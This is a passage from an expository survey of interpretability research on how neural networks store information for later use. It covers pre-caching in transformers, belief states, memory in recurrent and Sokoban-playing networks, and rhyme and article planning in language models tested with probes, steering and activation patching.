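Rofin and colleagues also trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of squares that do not affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than that of squares that do. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part was not clearly different from zero (95 percent confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached part was positive (0.6 to 3.1), and the shared part appeared to be larger (2.9 to 9.9). Much of the information with no immediate use in this model therefore seems to be a by-product of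 reusing the same weights.

A four-layer model trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for its myopic counterpart. That gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's, even though the model is much smaller, so size alone does not determine how much pre-caching helps. Grammatical features such as parts of speech came mainly from the direct part. A token's position in the full story, which the model had to infer from a 64-token extract, depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

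Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used an intervention instead. They took features from a sparse autoencoder and set each to zero at the token where it was most active. They kept the text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed over a window of ten tokens. The score for each feature was

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next-token prediction).

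Q ranged from 0.002, for a feature that responds to script and stylesheet references in web pages, to about 13,700, for one that responds to class and method definitions in code. The second ratio is so large partly because its denominator is tiny, but a next-token test would find almost no effect from that feature. Rofin and colleagues dropped 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them changed too little within the ten-token window, though some of those may act only beyond it.

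To find out which features make later tokens predictable, they then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the current activations, and checked which features lined up with the directions the maps used. Features with a high Q tended to contribute less, the opposite of what we would expect if pre-caching explained this look-ahead. Most of the information a linear map can extract about upcoming tokens therefore seems to come from features that also help with the next one, as the breadcrumbs account predicts.

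This is compatible with the growth of the myopia gap in Pythia. The myopia gap measures how much worse a model becomes without training pressure to prepare for later tokens, while the correlation concerns which features reveal upcoming words to a linear map. A feature that tracks the structure of a program could lower the loss at many later tokens without revealing any particular word. Gemma 2 is also a single model at a single size, so it can't show a trend with size. Both findings can hold if large models pre-cache more information and most of that information doesn't let a linear map predict the next few words.

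### Same next token, different futures

A network may also need to store information that makes no difference to the next token in order to infer what process is producing the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state. After each token, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the states that were likely to emit that token.

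One of their examples repeats a simple cycle: 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the sequence began sees two tokens:

| Tokens seen | What the observer believes comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |

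Both histories give the same next-token prediction but different predictions for the token after that. A recurrent network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose the difference between the histories before it needed it. To predict as well as possible at every step, the network has to keep in its hidden state everything about the past that helps predict the whole future, which is the information that excess entropy measures. The argument is weaker for a transformer, because it can attend to the earlier tokens again.

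Shai and colleagues nevertheless found belief states in small transformers. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern when plotted, and a linear map recovered the same pattern from the final layer of the residual stream. Another process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

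For the XOR process, Shai and colleagues could recover the full pattern only by combining all the layers. The final layer represented it poorly, which makes sense because that layer only has to produce the next token. In a standard transformer, later tokens do not read the final layer's output, so an intervention there could not reveal delayed use through the cache. These experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and did not test whether the models used the beliefs.

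*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention changes the ideal updating rule. Later work has also used interventions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents and found a separate belief state for each agent. When they replaced one agent's belief state with the one from another sequence, the next-token prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied. The intervention worked less well for some other processes, and they measured its effect only on the next token.

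In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, and the language models had to work out each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief at the last ten positions generally moved the next-token prediction towards the one implied by that belief.

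Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs in a direction that leaves the correct next-token prediction unchanged. Probes on later layers still found the change when it was made in the second half of the network, but the network often restored the original value when it was made in earlier layers. They say it is unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions at later positions. Measuring the intervention's effects over a longer horizon would answer this.

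### What each account predicts for an intervention

The accounts lead to different expectations if a researcher alters a stored feature and follows the effect from lag 0 onwards.

| Origin of the feature | Effect at lag 0 | Effect at later lags |
|---|---|---|
| Breadcrumbs | Clear | Present wherever later outputs need the same feature |
| Pre-caching | Small or zero | Appears when a later computation reads the feature |
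| Sharing of weights across positions | Small or zero where the feature has no current use | Possibly zero at every lag |
| Belief state | Zero if the old and new beliefs give the same next-token prediction | Appears when later tokens make the predictions differ |

If intervening on a feature has no effect at lag 0, the feature may therefore be either pre-cached for later use or a by-product of shared weights. Measuring the effect over a longer window can distinguish the two, provided that the later input makes the feature useful. The size of the training gradient doesn't show how long the window should be, because a feature that is often useful at short range can have the same size gradient as one that is rarely useful at long range.

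In the repeating cycle, a researcher could replace the belief that follows "0, 1" with the one that follows "1, 0". The predicted chance that the next token is 0 would stay at 1/2. One step later, averaged over the two possible tokens, the predicted chance of a 0 should fall from 1 to 1/4 in a recurrent network that predicts perfectly. In a transformer, it might not fall at all, because the next position can recompute the belief from the unaltered tokens in the cache. To test whether the model can use the stored belief, the researcher would also have to alter or block those cached tokens.

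## How recurrent networks hold plans until they are needed

A recurrent network cannot go back to earlier inputs, so it must keep anything it will need later in its hidden state, which changes at every step. A stored value may fade slowly enough to stay readable, or it may settle at a level that the network returns to after small disturbances. This affects how long a researcher has to watch after an intervention, because the effect eventually dies out in the first case but may last indefinitely in the second.

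### Gates, decay and stable states

In a common design called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each number h in the hidden state changes as follows:

h(t) = z · h(t−1) + (1 − z) · n(t),

where n(t) is a candidate for the new value and z is a gate between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the current input and the previous state. A gate close to 1 preserves the old value, and a gate close to 0 overwrites it.

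If one such number stores the colour of the key, and z stays at 0.9 and n at 0 all along the corridor, the value fades to about 2 percent of its original size by the time the agent reaches the doors. With z at 0.99, 69 percent is left. The training gradient shrinks at the same rate on its way back, and so does the difference between the altered and unaltered runs if a researcher changes the value.

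Feedback can prevent this decay. For example, a unit might have the update h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1)), where tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.1, the unit goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at about 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. It can therefore store one bit for as long as it runs. If we replace the 2 with 0.5, the unit's value shrinks toward zero wherever it starts. The first unit is called bistable because it has two stable states, and the second is monostable because it has one. A system with several is multistable.

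An intervention on a bistable unit has a lasting effect only if it is large enough to push the unit into its other stable state. If a researcher moves the value from 0.96 to 0.5, it returns to above 0.95 within four steps, but if they move it to −0.1, it goes to −0.96 and stays there. A change that is too small can therefore make the stored bit look unused at later steps. Copying in the value from a run with the other colour avoids this problem.

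Bakija, De Geeter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent can remember a cue for any length of time. Their agent sees the cue once, receives the same uninformative observation for T steps, and must then act on the cue. If its network is monostable, every hidden state drifts towards the same resting state during the wait. An output that was correct after every possible delay would have to give the same answer at the resting state. Since every cue leads to that state, the answer could not depend on the cue.

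This argument requires an output that varies continuously with the state. Bakija and colleagues say the argument also holds without continuity, but a value that halves at every step is a counterexample. In exact arithmetic, the value keeps its sign forever, and an output could depend on the sign alone. A real computer would eventually round the value to zero.

GRUs can be multistable because their gates depend on the state. In several newer designs, including state-space models and a simplified GRU called minGRU, the gates don't depend on the state, so the network can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. These designs have exactly one resting state for any constant input.

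Bakija and colleagues tested the theory in T-shaped mazes with corridors of one to three steps, using 90 networks of three state-dependent designs, each network with five recurrent units. When they lengthened the corridor to 100 steps, none of the monostable networks solved the maze, but most of the bistable ones did. The bistable networks kept working in corridors of up to a million steps. Among the networks that trained on 100-step corridors and learned the task, the bistable ones coped with longer corridors but did worse in shorter ones, apparently because their states needed many steps to settle. A network can thus store a value before it can use it properly.

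A second task required both kinds of memory. The agent saw a table of directions once, then passed through a series of mazes, each of which began with a number that indicated which entry to use. The minGRU networks did better than purely bistable ones in series of up to 100 mazes, but chose at random after 10,000. Networks with half minGRU and half bistable units did much better than either in long series, and some were still nearly perfect at 10,000. In such a network, an intervention on one unit might fade within a few mazes while an intervention on another changed every later choice.

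### Temporal Range

To measure how far back an agent's outputs depend on its inputs, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, propose a single number. For each observation in a window of T steps, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in it would change each later output. The average of these sensitivities is the observation's weight, w(t), and the score is a weighted average of the distances from the end of the window:

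Temporal Range = Σ w(t) · (T − t) / Σ w(t).

The score is k if only the final output counts and that output depends only on the observation k steps earlier. A GRU agent trained to copy, at every step, the observation from k steps before scored 8.4 for k = 1 and 12.2 for k = 10. An agent with another recurrent design, Long Expressive Memory, scored 10.6 and 16.6. Both agents scored higher for the longer delay, but their scores for k = 1 greatly overstated the delay.

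Some of that error comes from the formula, which measures every distance from the end of the window even though the weights include outputs from earlier in it. Suppose a policy always copies the previous observation, and the window has four steps. The first three observations have weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 and distances of 3, 2 and 1, so the score is 3 divided by 11/6, or about 1.6. In a 64-step window it would be 13.3, although the true lag is still 1. The score is therefore safer for comparing agents over the same window than for counting steps.

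Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a more direct test by rebuilding the hidden state at every step from only the most recent observations. On the ten-step copying task, a larger Long Expressive Memory agent scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 18 observations, but 0.05 with nine. Nine observations cannot include the one from ten steps earlier, so we would expect this drop if the agent was really copying it.

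A more basic limitation is that derivatives describe only tiny changes. In the bistable unit above, a tiny change near 0.96 shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, so less than a ten-millionth of it remains after ten steps. But replacing the red key with a blue one could move the unit permanently to −0.96. Temporal Range can therefore give almost no weight to the kind of memory that lasts longest.

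A low score can therefore mean either that the network forgot the information or that it stored it stably. On a task that requires recalling the first observation, the GRU agent's derivative score was only 3.7. Its task performance was also poor, at 0.36 out of 1, which suggests that it had mostly forgotten the observation, but the derivative alone could not show this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe their measure as local to one run and leave checks with larger changes to future work. When they cannot differentiate an agent's policy, they train a second agent on the same task and measure that one instead, so the result tells us more about the task than about the original network.

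### When the intervention has the wrong form

An intervention can fail if it assumes the wrong storage format, even if it is the right size and is followed for long enough. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and even the smallest repeated 95 percent of the sequences correctly.

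The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state separate from those for other positions. To test it, Csordás and colleagues searched for the best subspaces and replaced the values in some of them with those from another sequence. They then let the network produce its whole output and checked whether exactly the intended tokens had changed. In a second version of the test, they looked for subspaces that stored pairs of neighbouring tokens.

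| Hidden units | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Change scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column comes from a different hypothesis. In the smallest networks, the gates let in a smaller share of each new token than of the one before. Csordás and colleagues suspected that a token had the same direction wherever it occurred, and that its size showed its position. The number 3.72 stores three digits in a similar way. No separate dimension holds the 7, but someone who knows the scheme can change it to a 5 by subtracting 0.2. The new intervention did the equivalent, adding

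s(j) × (new token − old token),

where s(j) is a scale learned for position j and the tokens are learned vectors. When they fixed the parameters that made the scale vary in this way, success in the 64-unit networks fell from 87 to 21 percent.

The scheme also explains how the networks read their memory. The largest component determines the first output. The network then receives that token as its next input and removes the token's contribution, which leaves the second token's component as the largest, and so on. Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes could not read the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks, but probes that removed one token before reading the next succeeded.

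A researcher who ran only the subspace tests would have found no effect at any lag in the smallest networks, even though their output depended entirely on the stored tokens. The scaled change also worked in the largest networks, where each position did have its own subspace, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores tokens by size. Csordás and colleagues studied only GRUs on one simple task, and they doubt that storing tokens this way could serve as a general memory, because the network has to read them in a fixed order.

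### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies have examined a recurrent network called a DRC (deep repeating ConvLSTM), which plays the game well and solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times per move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board.

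Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the agent's state to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it or push a box off it. They then used the probes' vectors to write a longer route into the state, in levels where the agent normally took a shorter one. After edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the longer route in 98.8 percent of cases when the edits concerned its own path and 80.6 percent when they concerned a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 and 4 percent of cases, respectively. However, the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step, so the experiment does not show how long one change would last.

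Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. In 82.5 percent of cases, their edits could redirect a box in at least one alternative direction. But when they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually made and followed a better one. They had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the state may have contradicted the change. The network also sees the whole board at every step, so it can work out a plan again, whereas an agent that saw a cue only once could not recover the cue this way.

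In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which represent the future movements of the boxes or the agent. A high value at one square of a "down" channel means the agent will push a box down when the box reaches that square. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent only the next action, eight mainly mark targets and other objects, and 21 have an unclear role.

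### From long-term to short-term channels

For each direction, the network has separate channels for moves roughly 0 to 10 steps ahead and 10 to 50 steps ahead. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose the agent will soon push the first box right from that square and will later push the second box down from it. With only one channel per direction, both plans would be active in the same way, and the agent might push the first box down.

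At first, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at the square. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only one stays active, but this suppression doesn't involve long-term channels. The network can therefore hold the second plan without it interfering with the first.

Gates control the handover. In each layer, a cell state c and a hidden state h change as follows:

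c(new) = f · c(old) + i · j, h = o · tanh(c(new)).

Here i is the proposed new content, j determines how much of it enters, f determines how much old content remains, and o scales the output. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel keeps the j gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly shut. After the push, the network receives new input showing that the box has moved, and this input clears "right" from the square. The j gate then opens, and the long-term "down" signal passes into the short-term channel, where it can control the next push.

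The f gate contributes little to preserving a plan here, although it looks like the obvious means of doing so. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its values with their average at the start of every step, performance fell by only 2.7 percent. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by 21 percent, and doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network seems to preserve a plan mainly by recomputing it from the previous hidden state, rather than by keeping a stored value unchanged.

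On boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, a plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the plan spread further, and the network then solved one 40-by-40 test level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

### What the next action and the whole episode reveal

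The first evidence for the two time ranges is that channel values predict future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues compared each channel's values at squares where a particular move would occur k steps later with its values at other squares. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen square of the first kind has a higher value than a randomly chosen square of the second, so guessing gives 50 percent. Short-term box channels scored over 95 percent for moves within the next ten steps. Long-term channels were more accurate for later moves, scoring close to or above 95 percent.

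To test whether the network uses what the channels hold, the researchers replaced the values in groups of channels with those the network would compute if it started from a blank state and saw only the previous observation. This removed older information, so the channels could still represent anything visible on the board a moment earlier, but not the results of longer planning. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 percent when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent when they did it to the 37 other channels. Part of that difference could reflect the number of channels, so they also tested 37 path channels chosen at random. Replacing the values in those lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent, about four times the drop from the 37 other channels.

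In a separate experiment on 10,000 moves, they edited channels to make the agent take a different next action. Putting the two experiments side by side almost reverses the order of importance:

| Channels edited | Success in changing the next action | Fall in solve rate after clearing older information |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action channels (8) | 98.9–99.7% | 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels, which include these |
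| Box- and agent-movement channels (30) | 88.1% | 57.6% for the 59 path channels, which include these |

The next-action channels almost completely determine what the agent does now, but the network could recompute most of what they hold from the latest observation and the path channels. The path channels affect the current move less directly, but they store what the network computed at earlier steps. A researcher who ranked channels only by their effect on the next action would place the path channels second, even though they are the network's main store of plans.

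In the same test, the agent-movement channels alone scored only 53.2 percent. These channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was pushing one. Some of the failures therefore came from testing the channels when their information had no role, as with the coloured key in the corridor.

However, the two columns of the table differ in more than their horizon. One experiment writes in a new direction and the other removes old information, and neither has separate results for the long-term channels. Two smaller experiments come closer to showing what a stored plan does. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partial routes in the starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network completed both and chose the longer. When the longer route had three squares left and the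 shorter still had two, it chose the shorter. A single change at the start therefore determined which plan the network chose, although this was tested in only one specially built level.

When a planned route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along the route and erase the plan. In the other experiment, making these values positive prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. This shows that long-term values affect later planning, but the experiment measured the effect on another internal value, not on a move.

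Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed both short-term and long-term channels. Other designs might solve the problem differently. Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain what determines when a DRC network switches from one box to another.

The crossing boxes would allow a more direct test of the horizon. A researcher could erase the second box's "down" move from every long-term channel at the shared square, leave the first box's plan alone, and let both runs continue. If the account of the handover is right, the first push should stay the same, and the erasure should change behavior only when the second box reaches the square. It might have no effect even then, because the network could have recomputed the missing move from the board. To test for this, the researcher would have to keep clearing the long-term channels at that square until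 the first box had passed.

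## Words that language models prepare in advance

A language model could plan words in a similar way to how the Sokoban network plans moves, by choosing a word before it reaches the place where the word belongs. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line has to rhyme with the first, and the model has to write most of the second line before it reaches the rhyme. It could write that line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

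Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they trained a substitute for part of the network, which represents that part's activity using 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time. The sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to combine rhyme and meaning only at the end of the line. These early features later made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

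A trace through a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the original network, so the researchers also intervened on the original. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. This changed the probable last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the end of the line. Those features had contributed to the word "like" by activating features that typically precede a comparison. Without them, the model wrote a line that led to the other candidate, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

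The intervention therefore had delayed effects on both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. The two versions of the line begin with the same three words. If we count each word as one token, they differ from lag 3 onwards, and "rabbit" would have come at lag 6. Someone who compared only the first word after the line break would have seen "His" both times.

Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" or "rabbit" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote an entirely different line that didn't rhyme, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

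This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word placed at the line break, but weaker evidence about how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have had plans that the 30 million features did not capture, or it may not have planned at all. Lindsey and colleagues offer the case as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is, and say their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

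### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned the two delayed effects into a definition. A model plans for a word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word later than the next token.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to produce a context in which the word fits.

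In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". That would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

Decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't meet either condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probes did fairly well on some models. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than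 10 percent of cases and usually kept the original one. The choice may have depended on other tokens as well, or the model may not have made it yet.

For their main tests they used the shortest possible plans. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". They ran this on five Qwen-3 models:

| Parameters | Wrote "an" where "an" was correct |
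|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model |
| 14 billion | More than 80 percent of the time |

In a second task, there are five dogs and four leave, and the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number remaining. The two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", but they did not use the result in time to choose the verb. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" worked less well at every size, and the models had few features for the planned nouns.

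Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the planned word while the model was still at "is". When "an" was correct, setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write it. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also responded, so they have the beginnings of the mechanism, although they often choose the wrong article.

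In these tasks, the planned word comes at lag 1 and its effect on the article comes at lag 0, so a next-token test would detect the plan. A short window may be enough when a plan shapes the words leading up to the planned word, but a plan that affects only the planned word can go undetected until that word is due.

### Rhyming without preparation

The Qwen-3 models seem to treat couplets in this second way. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed 60 percent with a full rhyme, or about 80 percent if matching vowels also count. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, from which the model retrieved the sound it had to match.

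To test the first condition, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a rhyme from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, not far below their normal rate. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered line and the original line, and had the model complete each with the intervention still in place. The new rhyme was equally likely after either line, so the altered words did not noticeably lead up to it.

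There were some exceptions over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this in 100 unrelated story openings, the models sometimes wrote the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often.

They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning. The training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training a model on text it has written itself may encourage more planning.

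### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

Building a substitute network for each model takes a lot of compute. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used steering, which takes less. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "light" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sing". They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token while the model read a new first line. They tested 10 groups of rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

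Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. The steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered ones produced the correct one, although steering was clearly less successful in two of the models that were weakest at rhyming. Steering also changed words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

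To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete the remaining fragment, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden". All 23 models completed the fragments with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Fragments from steered lines produced the new rhyme about as often as fragments from ordinary lines produced the original one.

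Maar and colleagues' result looks like backward planning in models where Hanna and Ameisen found almost none, and both studies include Qwen-3. The tests probably explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the first line, so it had to stay in the prompt, and the model could retrieve the rhyme directly from it. The words in between then had little to contribute. Maar and colleagues prevented this direct retrieval, so any help from those words became visible. Their test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on this help when the first line is also available. Some of the help may also come from the line's topic. Poems that rhyme with "light" may often be about the night or the sun, and a steering vector averaged over such lines could carry the topic as well as the sound.

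They ran a similar test on questions. For 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", they steered at the question mark from one answer towards the other. The steering changed how often the intended noun appeared, and it also shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. These included models with a billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a". The results are compatible because a model can become more likely to write "an" without becoming likely enough to get the answer right. The tasks also differ, since one is to answer a question and the other is to complete a definition.

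In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of steering's effect on rhyme to two attention heads, which move information between tokens. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four examples, this reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect on the next word. Both heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contribute much to the prediction at only a few positions, usually late in the line. The rhyme is therefore available throughout the second line, but an experimenter who altered these heads near its start might see very little effect.

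### Moving the rhyme to the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested at which token language models store the rhyme, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the final word of the second line better than probes one token later, even though the later probes were closer to that word. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The final word came about eight tokens after the break, and in ordinary text, probes predicting that far ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

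They then used activation patching on five pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to rhyme with, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". In this example, they copied the activations of one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, at every layer, and counted how many second lines now rhymed with "fear". They took 20 samples for each pair. The table gives results for four of the models.

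| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to interventions at the line break. In all the other models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, which later tokens can attend to directly. A probe could still decode the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but as far as this experiment could show, these two models did not use the information there.

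In layer-by-layer patching of Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word of the line changed the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, the effect dropped sharply and patches at the line break began to work, reaching a peak effect of 63 percent at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads had copied changed the rhyme in 57 percent of cases, but replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect.

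This explains why the layer matters as much as the token. If a researcher patches the line break before layer 28, the heads can still bring in the original rhyme afterwards. If the researcher patches the last word well after layer 30, the copy at the break is already in place. Either patch would have almost no measured effect, even if the researcher followed the model's output to the end of the line. The percentages are rough because results varied a good deal among the five pairs, and the 95 percent interval for the peak runs from 48 to 78 percent. Steering showed the same pattern with more data, reaching 85 to 95 percent at the break between layers 30 and 40.

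### Why the rhyme studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement about location comes from which models each team tested. Maar and colleagues found pronounced effects at the line break in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui agree about Gemma3 27B and did not test Gemma2 9B. Only Lindsey and colleagues report on a third case, Claude 3.5 Haiku. So keeping the rhyme at the line break is unusual, and size alone doesn't explain it, since Gemma2 9B does it and Llama-3.1-70B does not.

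What a successful patch shows depends on where it is applied. Patching the last word of a line is like having the model read "fear" instead of "fright". We would expect this to change the rhyme even in a model that made no plan and looked back for a rhyme only when it needed one. A changed rhyme therefore shows that the model uses a stored word many tokens later, but not that it had already chosen the next rhyming word. An effect from patching the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved information there. That information may be only the sound to match, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features at the line break represented particular words.

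The studies also measured different outcomes. Lindsey and colleagues looked at one particular word and the words that led to it, while Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the earlier words made it easier for the model to reach a rhyme it could already find, and Maar and colleagues asked whether those words suggested a rhyme on their own. A model such as Qwen3-32B can therefore show no causal effect at the line break, a strong one at the last word, and a modest one on the words in between, without any of the results being wrong.

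### How far ahead the information reaches

In a couplet, the planned word is always about one line ahead, but the grammar and path-finding tasks in *Internal Planning in Language Models* vary in how far ahead a model needs to look. The paper compresses everything a small model computes while reading a prompt into one code, and the model's final state at each generated token into another. It then measures the mutual information between the two codes.

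On the grammar task, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt shared more information with the second node than with the first. The paper suggests that the node next to the goal is easier to determine, so the model may partly work backwards from the goal.

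Some graphs had two correct paths and one incorrect path, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, its processing of the prompt still shared more information with the other correct path than with the incorrect one. It shared 7.6 times as much on short paths, where the model succeeded 92 percent of the time, and 1.45 times as much on longer paths, where it succeeded 60 percent of the time. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

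These are correlations, and part of the contrast comes from the tasks. Ten tokens into a sentence, the model has had many choices since the prompt ended, so the prompt can determine less of what follows, whereas a graph fixes the correct paths from the beginning. The results still suggest that no single window will suit every task, because the distance over which stored information matters depends on the task.

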